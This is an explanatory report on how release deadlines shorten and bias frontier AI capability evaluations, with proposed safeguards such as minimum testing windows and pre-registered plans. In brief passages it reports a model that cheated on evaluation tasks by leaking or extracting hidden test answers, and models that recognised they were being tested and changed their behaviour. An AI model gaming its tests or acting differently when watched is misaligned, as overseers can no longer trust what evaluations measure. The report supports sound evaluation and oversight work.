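# How AI developers can protect capability evaluations from release deadlines

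## How do release deadlines weaken capability evaluations?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. The companies that build the most powerful models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these tests before major releases. The tests that matter most for safety check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems, or automate AI research. These companies sometimes set launch dates before testing begins. A fixed date can shorten the tests, cause them to be run on an unfinished version of the model, or bias how people interpret the results.

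The tests take several forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, for example on laboratory work with viruses. Agentic tests give the model tools and a long job to finish, such as breaking into a practice network. Red-teamers probe the model by hand for harmful behaviour. In an uplift study, some people attempt a difficult task with the model's help and others attempt it without, and the evaluators compare the two groups. Company staff do much of this work, and external evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute do some of it. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with external evaluators, though questions remained about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

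### From a score to a release decision

Most of these companies have a safety framework, a published policy on testing for severe risks and responding to them. These frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must provide stronger protections. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for instance, is the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher who works for the company remotely. A company can usually still release a model that crosses a threshold, but it must first put safeguards in place. In a 2024 safety update, OpenAI said it would not release a model that crossed the "Medium" risk level until safeguards had brought the score back down to "Medium".

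The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the report on tests and safeguards that Anthropic published with the model, describes the steps from testing to a decision on protections. Specialist teams at Anthropic tested the model for biological, cyber and AI-research abilities and wrote up their findings. A separate internal team criticized the write-up. Both documents then went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the company's framework. They decided which level of protection the model needed. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and advises leadership. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that the group had found that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached the "High" threshold in any of the three risk areas the company tracks.

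A launch can go ahead on schedule without new safeguards if evaluators find that the model lacks the capability in question. Showing that a model lacks a capability is much harder than showing that it has one.

### What "we found nothing" is worth

A model that writes a working attack on a practice network has shown that it can, but a failure has several possible explanations. The model may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but refuse to use it because of safety training that a user could later get around. The instructions may have been poor, or the testing software may have crashed halfway. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that readers of developers' reports often cannot tell which explanation accounts for a low score.

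Evaluators use elicitation to get a model to show its full ability. They rewrite prompts, supply tools, allow repeated attempts, and fine-tune the model by training it further on specialized material. They also build scaffolds, software around the model that lets it plan, run programs and correct itself. One experimental scaffold more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's performance on an automated test of AI-research ability, compared with Anthropic's standard scaffold. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI abilities, cites METR's finding that on certain agentic tasks the choice of elicitation mattered much more than the choice of model version. It concludes that a claim about capabilities without a description of the elicitation "is really just a claim about a testing configuration."

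An evaluator's chance of detecting a harmful capability depends partly on how many attempts they have the time and computing power to run. If a model succeeds at a harmful task in 5% of its tries, an evaluator who runs the task once has a 5% chance of seeing a success. Running it thirty times raises the chance of seeing at least one success to about 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰).

Deadlines are a special problem for safety tests because cutting short a test for a dangerous ability makes the model look safer than it is, and nobody who wants the launch has a reason to object. The product team does have a reason to complain when the team cuts short a test for a desirable ability, since that makes the product look worse than it is.

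### Where the damage happens

Testing comes near the end of a model's development. When training runs late and the launch date holds, the testing period absorbs the delay.

The simplest way to save time is to run fewer tests, and the obvious ones to cut are slow, such as uplift studies that need human participants or new tests for abilities that the last model did not have. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones, build custom scaffolds or re-run failed tests, so they fall back on public benchmarks and basic prompting and often find only the obvious vulnerabilities. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues more harshly that companies with a commercial interest in release will choose tests that confirm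 the model is ready and will cut the time for adversarial work. That claim is more about incentives than measurement, but it is consistent with the pressure that deadlines create.

Cuts in elicitation are harder to spot than cuts in the list of tests, since a table of results looks the same whether the team spent two days or two months on each row. METR was unusually open about the limits of its work on o3. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said that it had done the evaluation in a relatively short time, with only simple scaffolds, and that it expected more elicitation effort to produce higher scores. Developers' own policies seldom specify how much effort elicitation requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies, gave one developer half marks on this point because it had promised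 to use prompting, fine-tuning and tools so as not to underestimate its models, but had not shown that this would match the effort of a real attacker. Such a promise sets no minimum amount of work, so a team can keep it by spending a single afternoon on elicitation.

A team that wants more testing time without delaying the launch can start earlier, on an unfinished model. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and users get the final one. METR, for example, received an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the release in February 2025. Early testing can inform later testing. OpenAI said that it used weaknesses outside experts found in earlier checkpoints of GPT-4o to build tests that would help it understand later ones. But an evaluation is weaker when an early result is used in place of a result on the finished model. Anthropic found that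 some checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 did better on weapons-related tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests, so it counted the highest score that any of them had reached. An evaluator with a single early checkpoint can't take this precaution. Charnock and colleagues add that the longer the testing period before launch, the more the model may change during it. If the launch date is fixed, waiting for the final checkpoint avoids this problem but leaves very little time for testing.

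Testers also need time to investigate odd results, such as a zero on a task that a weaker model could do, or a suspiciously high score. They have to read the transcripts to find out whether the software broke, the model refused, or it found a way to cheat. METR (2026), which tested the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reported that its measurement on a suite of software tasks depended heavily on how it detected and treated such results. Models can also recognize that they are being tested and change their behavior. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, highlights that Apollo Research failed to get a meaningful result from that model for this reason. More time might not have solved Apollo's problem, but a tester who encounters it in the last days before a launch can do little except record it.

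The same system card describes another consequence of haste under the heading of evaluation integrity under time pressure. Anthropic's staff had used Claude Opus 4.6 itself to debug the software that was testing it, to analyse results and to fix faults. Anthropic did not think this had been a significant risk with this model, since it had found no sign of dangerous, coherent goals in it. But it warned that with compressed timelines teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand." A fault introduced into the testing software this way can distort many scores at once.

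Even sound tests are of little use if the results come too late. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and say that a few hours or days "signals a hurried approach to risk management." In their model example, the team gets two weeks after all the tests have finished just to interpret the results. Without that time, the company may in effect have decided to release the model before the team has interpreted the results. It may already have booked computing capacity, briefed the press and told its customers, which makes it harder to change the decision if a result is alarming.

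Finally, deadlines can influence how developers interpret borderline results, which are common because developers deliberately set their test thresholds low. A score below the threshold is meant to rule out the danger, so a model that scores above it may still be safe, but the developer needs other evidence to show that. Claude Opus 4.6 roughly reached the limits Anthropic had set in advance for ruling out the AI-research threshold. Anthropic then relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher, though some thought it might with powerful enough scaffolding. Anthropic's judgment may well have been right. In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz expected that proper testing would have supported release, but objected that "thresholds exist for a reason" and that outside testers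 now got only days. When test scores can't settle the question, a launch date can sway the judgment even if everyone acts in good faith, because people check inconvenient results for errors and accept convenient ones. McCaslin and colleagues call this risk "goal-post shifting".

### Why several tests may be no safer than one

Running several tests helps when they fail for unrelated reasons, because one test can catch a danger that another misses. A release deadline weakens this protection because it gives all the tests a shared reason to fail.

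Suppose a model does have a dangerous ability, and a company runs three tests for it, each of which misses the danger 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, one launch in a thousand. Now suppose that one launch in five is rushed. In a rushed launch each test misses 40% of the time, for the reasons above. In the other launches each test misses only 2.5% of the time. (The figures are invented; nobody has measured such rates.)

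| Kind of launch | Share of launches | One test misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed | 20% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Unhurried | 80% | 2.5% | about 0.002% |
| All launches together | 100% | 10% | about 1.3% |

Each test's average miss rate is still 10% (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5%), so anyone who audited the tests one at a time would see no change. But the chance that all three fail together has risen from 0.1% to about 1.3%, and almost all of that risk comes from the rushed launches.

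In this example, giving evaluators more time can reduce the risk more than adding a fourth test. If they had enough time to bring the miss rate in rushed launches down from 40% to 20%, the risk would fall from 1.3% to about 0.16% with the same three tests. A fourth test of the same quality would reduce it only to 0.5%, because that test would be rushed along with the others. If the misses were independent, the fourth test would cut the risk tenfold. The table's figures are too low if the three tests don't fail independently within a rushed launch, for example because they share an early checkpoint or a broken piece of software.

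### GPT-4o, spring 2024

The best-documented early case is OpenAI's GPT-4o, launched in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to speed through testing to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Its sources were three people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." GPT-4o was the first major use of OpenAI's new framework for catastrophic risks, and testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

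OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams, and said that OpenAI had committed to allocating more time in future. An anonymous member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, said that one week had been enough to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its whole approach.

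The same person described how the team had prepared. In April, the team and company leaders, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, agreed that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming. The team held dry runs in the weeks before the model arrived, and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators in several cities ready to start as soon as it did. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results.

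These preparations show that the team took the tests seriously. The fallback was sensible because a bad result would not have forced a choice between safety and the launch. But the preparations also show that everything could change except the date. The reporting does not suggest that GPT-4o had a dangerous ability that the tests missed, and employees had expected it to pass. Two other statements in the story are weaker evidence about this launch than they may seem. Jan Leike, who resigned days after it, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he was complaining about the company in general. William Saunders spoke of rushed safety work done to meet a shipping date, but he had left in February, before these tests.

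### The Financial Times report, April 2025

Less than a year later, the complaint extended beyond one launch. In "OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time" (*Financial Times*, 11 April 2025), Cristina Criddle reported that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate OpenAI's newest models, according to eight people familiar with the company's testing. Some testers had less than a week for o3, whereas testers had six months for GPT-4, which launched in 2023. Her sources blamed competition, and one who was testing o3 called the haste "reckless". *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces most of the article.

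A person who tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months of testing. With only days to test before release, they would have found those capabilities well after the model was released.

OpenAI had also committed to eliciting capabilities by testing fine-tuned versions of its models, for instance to see whether training on virology data would make a model more useful for building a more transmissible virus. Criddle reported that it had done so only to a limited extent, with an older and less capable model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* (2025) noted that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini included such a result for GPT-4o but none for its newer models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that without such tests the companies could be underestimating the worst risks. A former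 member of the technical staff also criticized OpenAI for running safety tests on checkpoints that it later updated.

OpenAI responded that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly through automation. It said that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning tests, but that it was confident its methods were the best available and that its reports made them transparent. It also said that the checkpoints it tested were "basically identical" to what it launched. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that the company had the balance between speed and thoroughness about right.

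The efficiency argument has some merit because calendar time is a crude measure of testing. A team with good automated tools can do in a week what took a month in 2023. But automation mainly speeds up existing tests. It may do less to speed up the search for dangers that nobody has a test for yet, and a discovery two months into testing seems more likely to have come from such a search. Most of Criddle's sources were anonymous, as the Washington Post's had been, and testers are likely to want more time. However, OpenAI did not dispute that the testing periods had become shorter, only that this had made the tests worse.

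### Five safeguards

Developers and outside researchers have proposed five organizational safeguards, each addressing a different way that deadlines weaken evaluations. A minimum evaluation window guarantees evaluators a set amount of time with the model before the release decision, so that they need not drop slow tests, skimp on elicitation or leave odd results unexplained. A pre-registered evaluation plan is a dated record, made before testing, of the planned tests, effort, thresholds and response to each result. It makes a dropped test visible and makes it harder to interpret a borderline score leniently. A release gate is a condition that the company must meet before it may release a model. A gate tied to the final checkpoint prevents the company from relying on tests of an earlier version or launching before the results are in. Separating evaluators from product teams reduces the pressure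 on the people who choose the tests and interpret the scores. The fifth safeguard is an officer or group with the power to stop a release when executives want to keep the date despite bad or missing results.

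## How long do evaluators need, and how long do they get?

Under two standards from 2025, an evaluation should take at least 20 business days. One is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers choose whether to sign it, but it is based on a binding law, the EU AI Act. In its safety and security chapter, signatories promise to test their models for "systemic risks", which include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control over a model.

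Under Appendix 3.4 of that chapter, companies commit to giving both their own testers and the external evaluators they bring in enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. How much time is enough depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The appendix gives the example of "a period of at least 20 business days", which it calls "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods".

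The other standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for evaluations by outsiders. The blogger miclchen quotes it in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* as saying that "at least 20 business days are often necessary" to complete the stages of an evaluation when the system is "substantially novel".

Neither text sets a hard minimum. The wording lets a developer justify allowing ten days by saying that its tests were familiar or that the model was not very novel. Appendix 3.4 also gives no calculation for the 20-day figure, so it is best read as experienced people's estimate of how long the work takes.

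The Code also lets a signatory do without external evaluators in two situations. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must introduce no materially different risk scenario, score no higher than the old one on quick benchmarks (apart from minor increases that add no material risk), and have no known difference that would make it more dangerous. The second is when the company can't find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, the company must treat the missing tests as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

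### What fills four weeks

Much of an evaluation happens before the first real test. The developer and the evaluators agree on terms and security rules, and the evaluators connect their software to the model and learn how the company's own tools work. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, for outside assessors. The evaluators then adapt their tests to the new model, do trial runs and fix whatever breaks before starting the runs that produce the scores.

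Interpreting the results can take as long as producing them. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some tasks, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Evaluators must then decide whether such a run counts as a success, a failure or neither, and sometimes repair the task and run it again. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to review and approve METR's post before it was published.

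More computing power shortens the runs, but it speeds up negotiating, designing, debugging and reading much less, because these depend on skilled people working through one problem after another. That is the best argument for setting a minimum evaluation period in days.

The value of a day also depends on what evaluators may do with the model. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat time as one of three aspects of access, next to access to the model itself and information about it. They found that evaluation periods range from nothing before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. They also propose three access levels:

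| Level | What evaluators get | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | "Black-box" access: they send prompts and see the outputs, with minimal information about the model | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | "Grey-box" access: a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, with substantial information | A significant jump in capability |
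| AL3 | "White-box" access: a full view of the internals and the ability to fine-tune, with comprehensive information | A step change in capability, a release decision that depends on the result, or privacy-preserving tools that can support such access |

The levels are meant to define the "appropriate" access that the Code requires but leaves undefined. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the Code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative processes. The AL3 condition about release decisions is demanding, because any developer that makes a release depend on an external evaluation would have a reason to give evaluators complete access to the model. Evaluators with deeper access also need more time, since permission to fine-tune a model is of little use in three days.

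### The windows that developers have disclosed

miclchen collected published testing times from system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so individual entries may still be wrong. (At least one source looks muddled. The list credits to "Stein et al." a sentence that appears almost word for word in a footnote by Charnock and colleagues.) The table gives the main entries. The last column is a calculation from the dates, and shows the largest number of weekdays that each period could contain.

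| Model and launch | External evaluator | Disclosed period | Weekdays, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 or 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
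| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week | 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days from 13 November | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
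| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Not stated; first checkpoint 12 days before launch | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organization | 2 to 9 April | 6 |

None of these periods reaches 20 business days, and most are about a quarter of that. The comparison is a little unfair for the earlier launches, which came before the Code was published in July 2025. But the periods did not get longer after that, and the shortest in the table is from 2026.

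The list covers only evaluations whose length was disclosed. Other evaluators may have had more time with the same models, or much less. It is hard to guess which way this biases the list, because developers have a reason to disclose long evaluations and evaluators have a reason to disclose short ones. Some disclosures are too vague for the table. For example, Google DeepMind reported that external groups had "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024, which may or may not have amounted to 20 business days.

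Different evaluators of the same model can also get different amounts of time, so the longest window can make testing look less rushed than it was. The *Financial Times* reported that some testers had less than a week with o3, while METR had at least two weeks. External red-teamers could use snapshots of GPT-4o starting in early March 2024, about ten weeks before launch, but OpenAI's own team had to fit its tests for catastrophic risks into one week.

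The list ends with GPT-5.5, but published descriptions of later models show how broad external testing has become. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning, and OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire on risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes alignment tests by the UK institute and Apollo, as well as the institute's tests of how well overseers can monitor the model. A count of days doesn't capture this range of access, which also gives evaluators more to do in the time they have.

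### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and hidden goals, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026. It received a second on the Monday, and Anthropic launched the model on Thursday 5 February. That left at most eight weekdays for testing, and miclchen reports that Apollo has indicated it had less time than that.

The model often recognized that it was being tested, so good behaviour in Apollo's existing tests would have proved little. Apollo needed new experiments. According to the system card, Apollo expected these to take "a significant amount of time" and chose not to give a formal assessment.

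Apollo was right not to supply a report listing some passed tests, which would have looked like reassurance. But the episode also shows a limit of external testing without a guaranteed window. Twenty business days might not have been enough to build a test that the model couldn't recognize, but they would have allowed a serious attempt. No rule made the launch depend on the assessment, so it went ahead without one.

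### When should the clock start?

The length of an evaluation window depends on which events mark its start and end. By miclchen's account, METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and the model launched on 7 August. There were 20 business days from the day of first access through the day before launch, so OpenAI met the standard by that count. But METR described its evaluation as three weeks of work, which is 15 business days, and there were only three full working days between the preliminary results and the launch.

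Appendix 3.4 has no rule for when the 20 days begin or for what happens if the model changes partway through. But it does name four tasks: designing, debugging, running and analysing evaluations. If the time is for these, days on which the evaluators can't do any of them should not count. A strict rule would start the clock when the evaluators have a working connection, the permissions they asked for and the information they need, and would stop it during long outages. It would also end the window before the release decision, so that managers have the analysis when they meet.

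The harder problem is what to do when the developer sends a new version. Suppose the clock restarts at every change. Developers would then hesitate to fix faults late in testing, because a small repair would cost them another four weeks. If it never restarts, a developer can give evaluators a weak version for 19 days and a strong one for the last. The Code's comparison between a new model and an already assessed one suggests a compromise. The clock would keep running if the new version scored about the same on quick benchmarks and had no known difference that raised the risk, and would restart if it was clearly more capable. (Whether tests of an earlier version can count at all is a separate matter.)

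None of these rules helps much unless the launch date moves with the start of the guaranteed window. If the launch date is fixed, a late training run would push the team to start the window on an unfinished version.

### What twenty days can show

Simple statistics help show how much a longer window helps. Suppose evaluators can run 15 independent attempts a day at a dangerous task, and the model never succeeds. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence, the largest *p* compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small *p*, this is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

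- After 3 days there are 45 attempts, and the success rate is probably below 3/45, or about 7%.
- After 8 days there are 120 attempts, and the limit falls to 3/120, or 2.5%.
- After 20 days there are 300 attempts, and the limit is 3/300, or 1%.

The difference matters because an attacker can also try many times. A model that succeeds in 2% of its attempts has about a 40% chance of failing every attempt in the three-day test, but would give an attacker who tried 50 times about a 64% chance of at least one success. At a 1% success rate, the attacker's chance is still about 39%. So even four weeks in which every attempt failed would not prove a model harmless in the hands of a patient attacker, at least for tasks where one success is enough and the attacker can recognize it.

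The calculation also overstates the advantage of the longer window, because a team with ten times the computing power could finish the 300 attempts in two days instead of 20. If evaluators needed only to repeat attempts, developers could reasonably offer them more machines instead of more time.

The calculation leaves out elicitation. Its limit applies only to the model with the prompts and tools the evaluators used. A model might succeed once in a thousand attempts with a crude scaffold and once in five with a good one. Evaluators who spent all 20 days on the crude scaffold would have about a 74% chance of seeing no success in 300 attempts, in which case they would report a rate below 1%. Evaluators who spent 17 days building the good scaffold and three running it would be almost certain to see the model succeed, even with fewer than a sixth as many attempts. These rates are invented, but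 scaffolds do sometimes make a large difference, as one did for Claude Opus 4.6.

For this reason, the Code's signatories promise effort as well as time. Under Appendix 3.2, their elicitation must at least match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. Under Appendix 3.4, testers must have enough staff, computing power and engineering support. A developer that gave its evaluators four weeks of access but only a few hundred prompts would follow the Code's example for testing time without allowing the thorough testing the Code is meant to ensure.

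### Deadlines in drug review

There is little direct evidence that longer windows catch more dangers. The best is the GPT-4 tester's account in the *Financial Times*, which says some dangerous capabilities emerged only after two months. The closest systematic evidence comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new drugs against target dates and makes many of its decisions just before those dates. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline more often had problems later, including withdrawals from the market on safety grounds and new warnings of severe risks. FDA staff disputed the finding and its data in a published reply. The researchers corrected their figures but stood by their conclusion.

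The study is observational, so the deadline may not be the cause. Difficult applications take longer to review, so riskier drugs could cluster near the deadline even if the deadline didn't affect reviewers' decisions. Few drugs go on to have serious safety problems, so the size of any effect is uncertain, and a few misclassified drugs could change the estimate substantially.

Even if the effect is real, it only partly applies to AI. Manufacturers finish their clinical trials before the FDA starts its review, so the deadline puts pressure on the reviewers but not on the trials. The AI equivalent of this review is the last stage of evaluation, when managers and safety staff interpret the scores. An AI launch date can shorten both that stage and the tests themselves. It also puts pressure on people whose employer profits from the launch, which isn't true of FDA reviewers. These differences suggest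 that deadlines could do more harm in AI than in drug review, but this is an inference and can't support a numerical estimate.

### Cost, scarcity and small releases

Developers have real reasons to resist a four-week minimum. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer evaluations tie up the employees who supervise them and can interfere with release schedules. Wider access also risks leaking secrets. Much of the burden comes from improvising, though, and they suggest that companies could reduce it by using standard terms, which shorten negotiations, and by appointing a dedicated liaison, as firms in other industries do for audits. A company that plans for the evaluation also loses less than four weeks of sales, since it can finish its documentation and safeguards while the evaluators work.

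The shortage of evaluators is harder to fix. A year has about 260 weekdays, so a team that spends 20 of them on each model can test 13 models if it does nothing else. OpenAI alone released at least five notable models between August 2025 and September 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Few organizations have the skills and security arrangements for this work, and several developers may want them in the same month. The Code's exception for companies that can't find an evaluator is realistic, but it allows a shortage of evaluators to lower the standard. Developers that want to maintain the standard would have to book evaluators well ahead or fund new ones.

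Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, could ease the shortage. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with such evaluators. Because they already have accounts, know the tools and can follow a model from training onwards, they spend more of the window testing. But evaluators are scarce, and each one embedded in one company is unavailable to the others.

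Frequent small releases are the strongest case against a uniform minimum. A developer that improves its model every few weeks could never finish a 20-day evaluation before the next version was ready, and most of those versions would hold few surprises. Charnock and colleagues' lowest access level allows for this, as does the Code's exception for similarly safe models. But many small updates can add up to a large change. Under the Code, a model can serve as the reference only if it came out before the Code did or has gone through the full risk assessment. A company therefore has to compare each update with such a model rather than with the last update it exempted, and the exception no longer applies once the updates have drifted far enough from the reference.

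That seems better than shortening the window for everyone, because it uses the four weeks on models that are clearly more capable than their predecessors, where testing is most likely to find something. Its weakness is that the company itself runs the quick benchmarks and decides whether an increase is minor, often shortly before a launch.

### Waiting before a model helps to build the next

All these windows end with a public release, but a developer can use a model inside the company much earlier, including for research on its successors. In November 2026 Amodei proposed that companies be legally required to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The wait would be "set at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a government agency could lengthen it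 substantially. Amodei wants to prevent a runaway loop in which each model quickly builds a better one without human understanding.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own, as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reproduces the commitment, which covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" and runs for "the first 14 days after training". This makes the start of the period clearer than in the EU Code, though Anthropic decides which models count as an advance.

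The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, treated the gap between the two numbers as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies to keep releasing models. Amodei had already said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plans to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now thought slowing to 85 km/h was a fairer comparison.

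Forecasters have estimated how much such waits would delay AI progress. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He expects a 14-day wait to delay them by about two weeks and four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so the two sets of estimates aren't independent. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the longer wait would apply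 to every incremental improvement from January 2027.

The waits also matter to evaluators in a practical way, because they leave a period when a trained model exists and the company has given up one of the model's most valuable uses. Fourteen days include ten working days, half the EU figure. Sixty days include about 43, enough for a full evaluation and a second attempt if the first goes wrong. Anthropic's commitment restricts how the company uses the model during those days but does not require the company to test it. Amodei's proposed law would add that requirement, since companies would have to complete a risk assessment each time they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally.

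## Does it help to fix the evaluation plan in advance?

Extra weeks of testing do little good if the developer can still drop the slow tests or decide, after seeing a worrying score, that the limit was too strict. Developers can guard against both with a pre-registered evaluation plan, written and dated before testing begins.

Medical researchers have registered trials in this way since about 2000, and the idea is now reaching AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, calls pre-registration best practice in its guidance for external evaluators, *Best Practice* (2026). Under its definition, evaluators write, review and approve both the experiments and a draft report of the results before they start setting up the model. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a six-phase protocol. Evaluators register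 the plan at the end of the third phase, before collecting any data, and finish with a report that explains every departure from it.

### What the plan has to contain

A plan fixed in advance protects an evaluation from a deadline only if it covers everything that a hurried team might cut, including effort. Besides the tests, it must specify a minimum number of attempts, a computing budget for each attempt, the number of working days for building scaffolds and prompts, and whether to test a version of the model without refusal training.

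Elicitation is the hardest part to fix in advance, because evaluators find out which prompts and tools work by trying them. They can fix the procedure instead. The International Network advises evaluators to split their test items into three sets: a handful for free experimentation, typically 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. Evaluators log each change, the reason for it and its effect. When the evaluation tests for a dangerous ability, this procedure also means that nobody can dismiss a high score by saying the evaluators tuned the model to the test.

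The thresholds need a rule for combining the tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes present practice as choosing a safety buffer, then setting a pass condition on a set of evaluations to indicate that the model is still that far from the real threshold. If the pass condition is vague, running more tests can make a dangerous model more likely to pass. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability and each of five tests independently has an 80% chance of revealing it. If one high score is enough to require stronger protections, the ability goes undetected only when all five tests miss it, which happens about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). If managers decide afterwards which test was the most informative, they will have at least one reassuring score to choose about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

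Plans also have to allow changes, since evaluators will find faults in their tests. Carro and colleagues stress that pre-registration allows departures from the plan but makes them visible. The plan doesn't have to be public either, which matters when the test items could help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. A developer could give a copy to an external evaluator, or publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the document, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text.

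### A plan for one risk

The table shows what a short plan for cyberattacks might look like. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The model can break into a well-defended company network, alone or with a skilled user |
| Date | Signed on 1 April, two weeks before evaluators receive the model; an external evaluator holds a copy |
| Tests | A: 20 tasks on practice networks. B: a search for unknown flaws in 10 programs. C: two outside specialists each spend five days attacking a practice network with the model's help |
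| Effort | A version without refusal training; at least 10 attempts at each task in A and each program in B; at least 8 working days building scaffolds, using tasks kept apart from the scored ones |
| Thresholds | A: the model solves 5 tasks at least once. B: it finds one serious flaw. C: either specialist gets in by a route they could not have managed alone |
| Decision | If all the tests are complete and below their thresholds, the company may release the model with its usual protections. If any test reaches its threshold, the company must put stronger protections in place first |
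| Unfinished tests | A test that is incomplete, faulty or short of the minimum effort counts as having reached its threshold |
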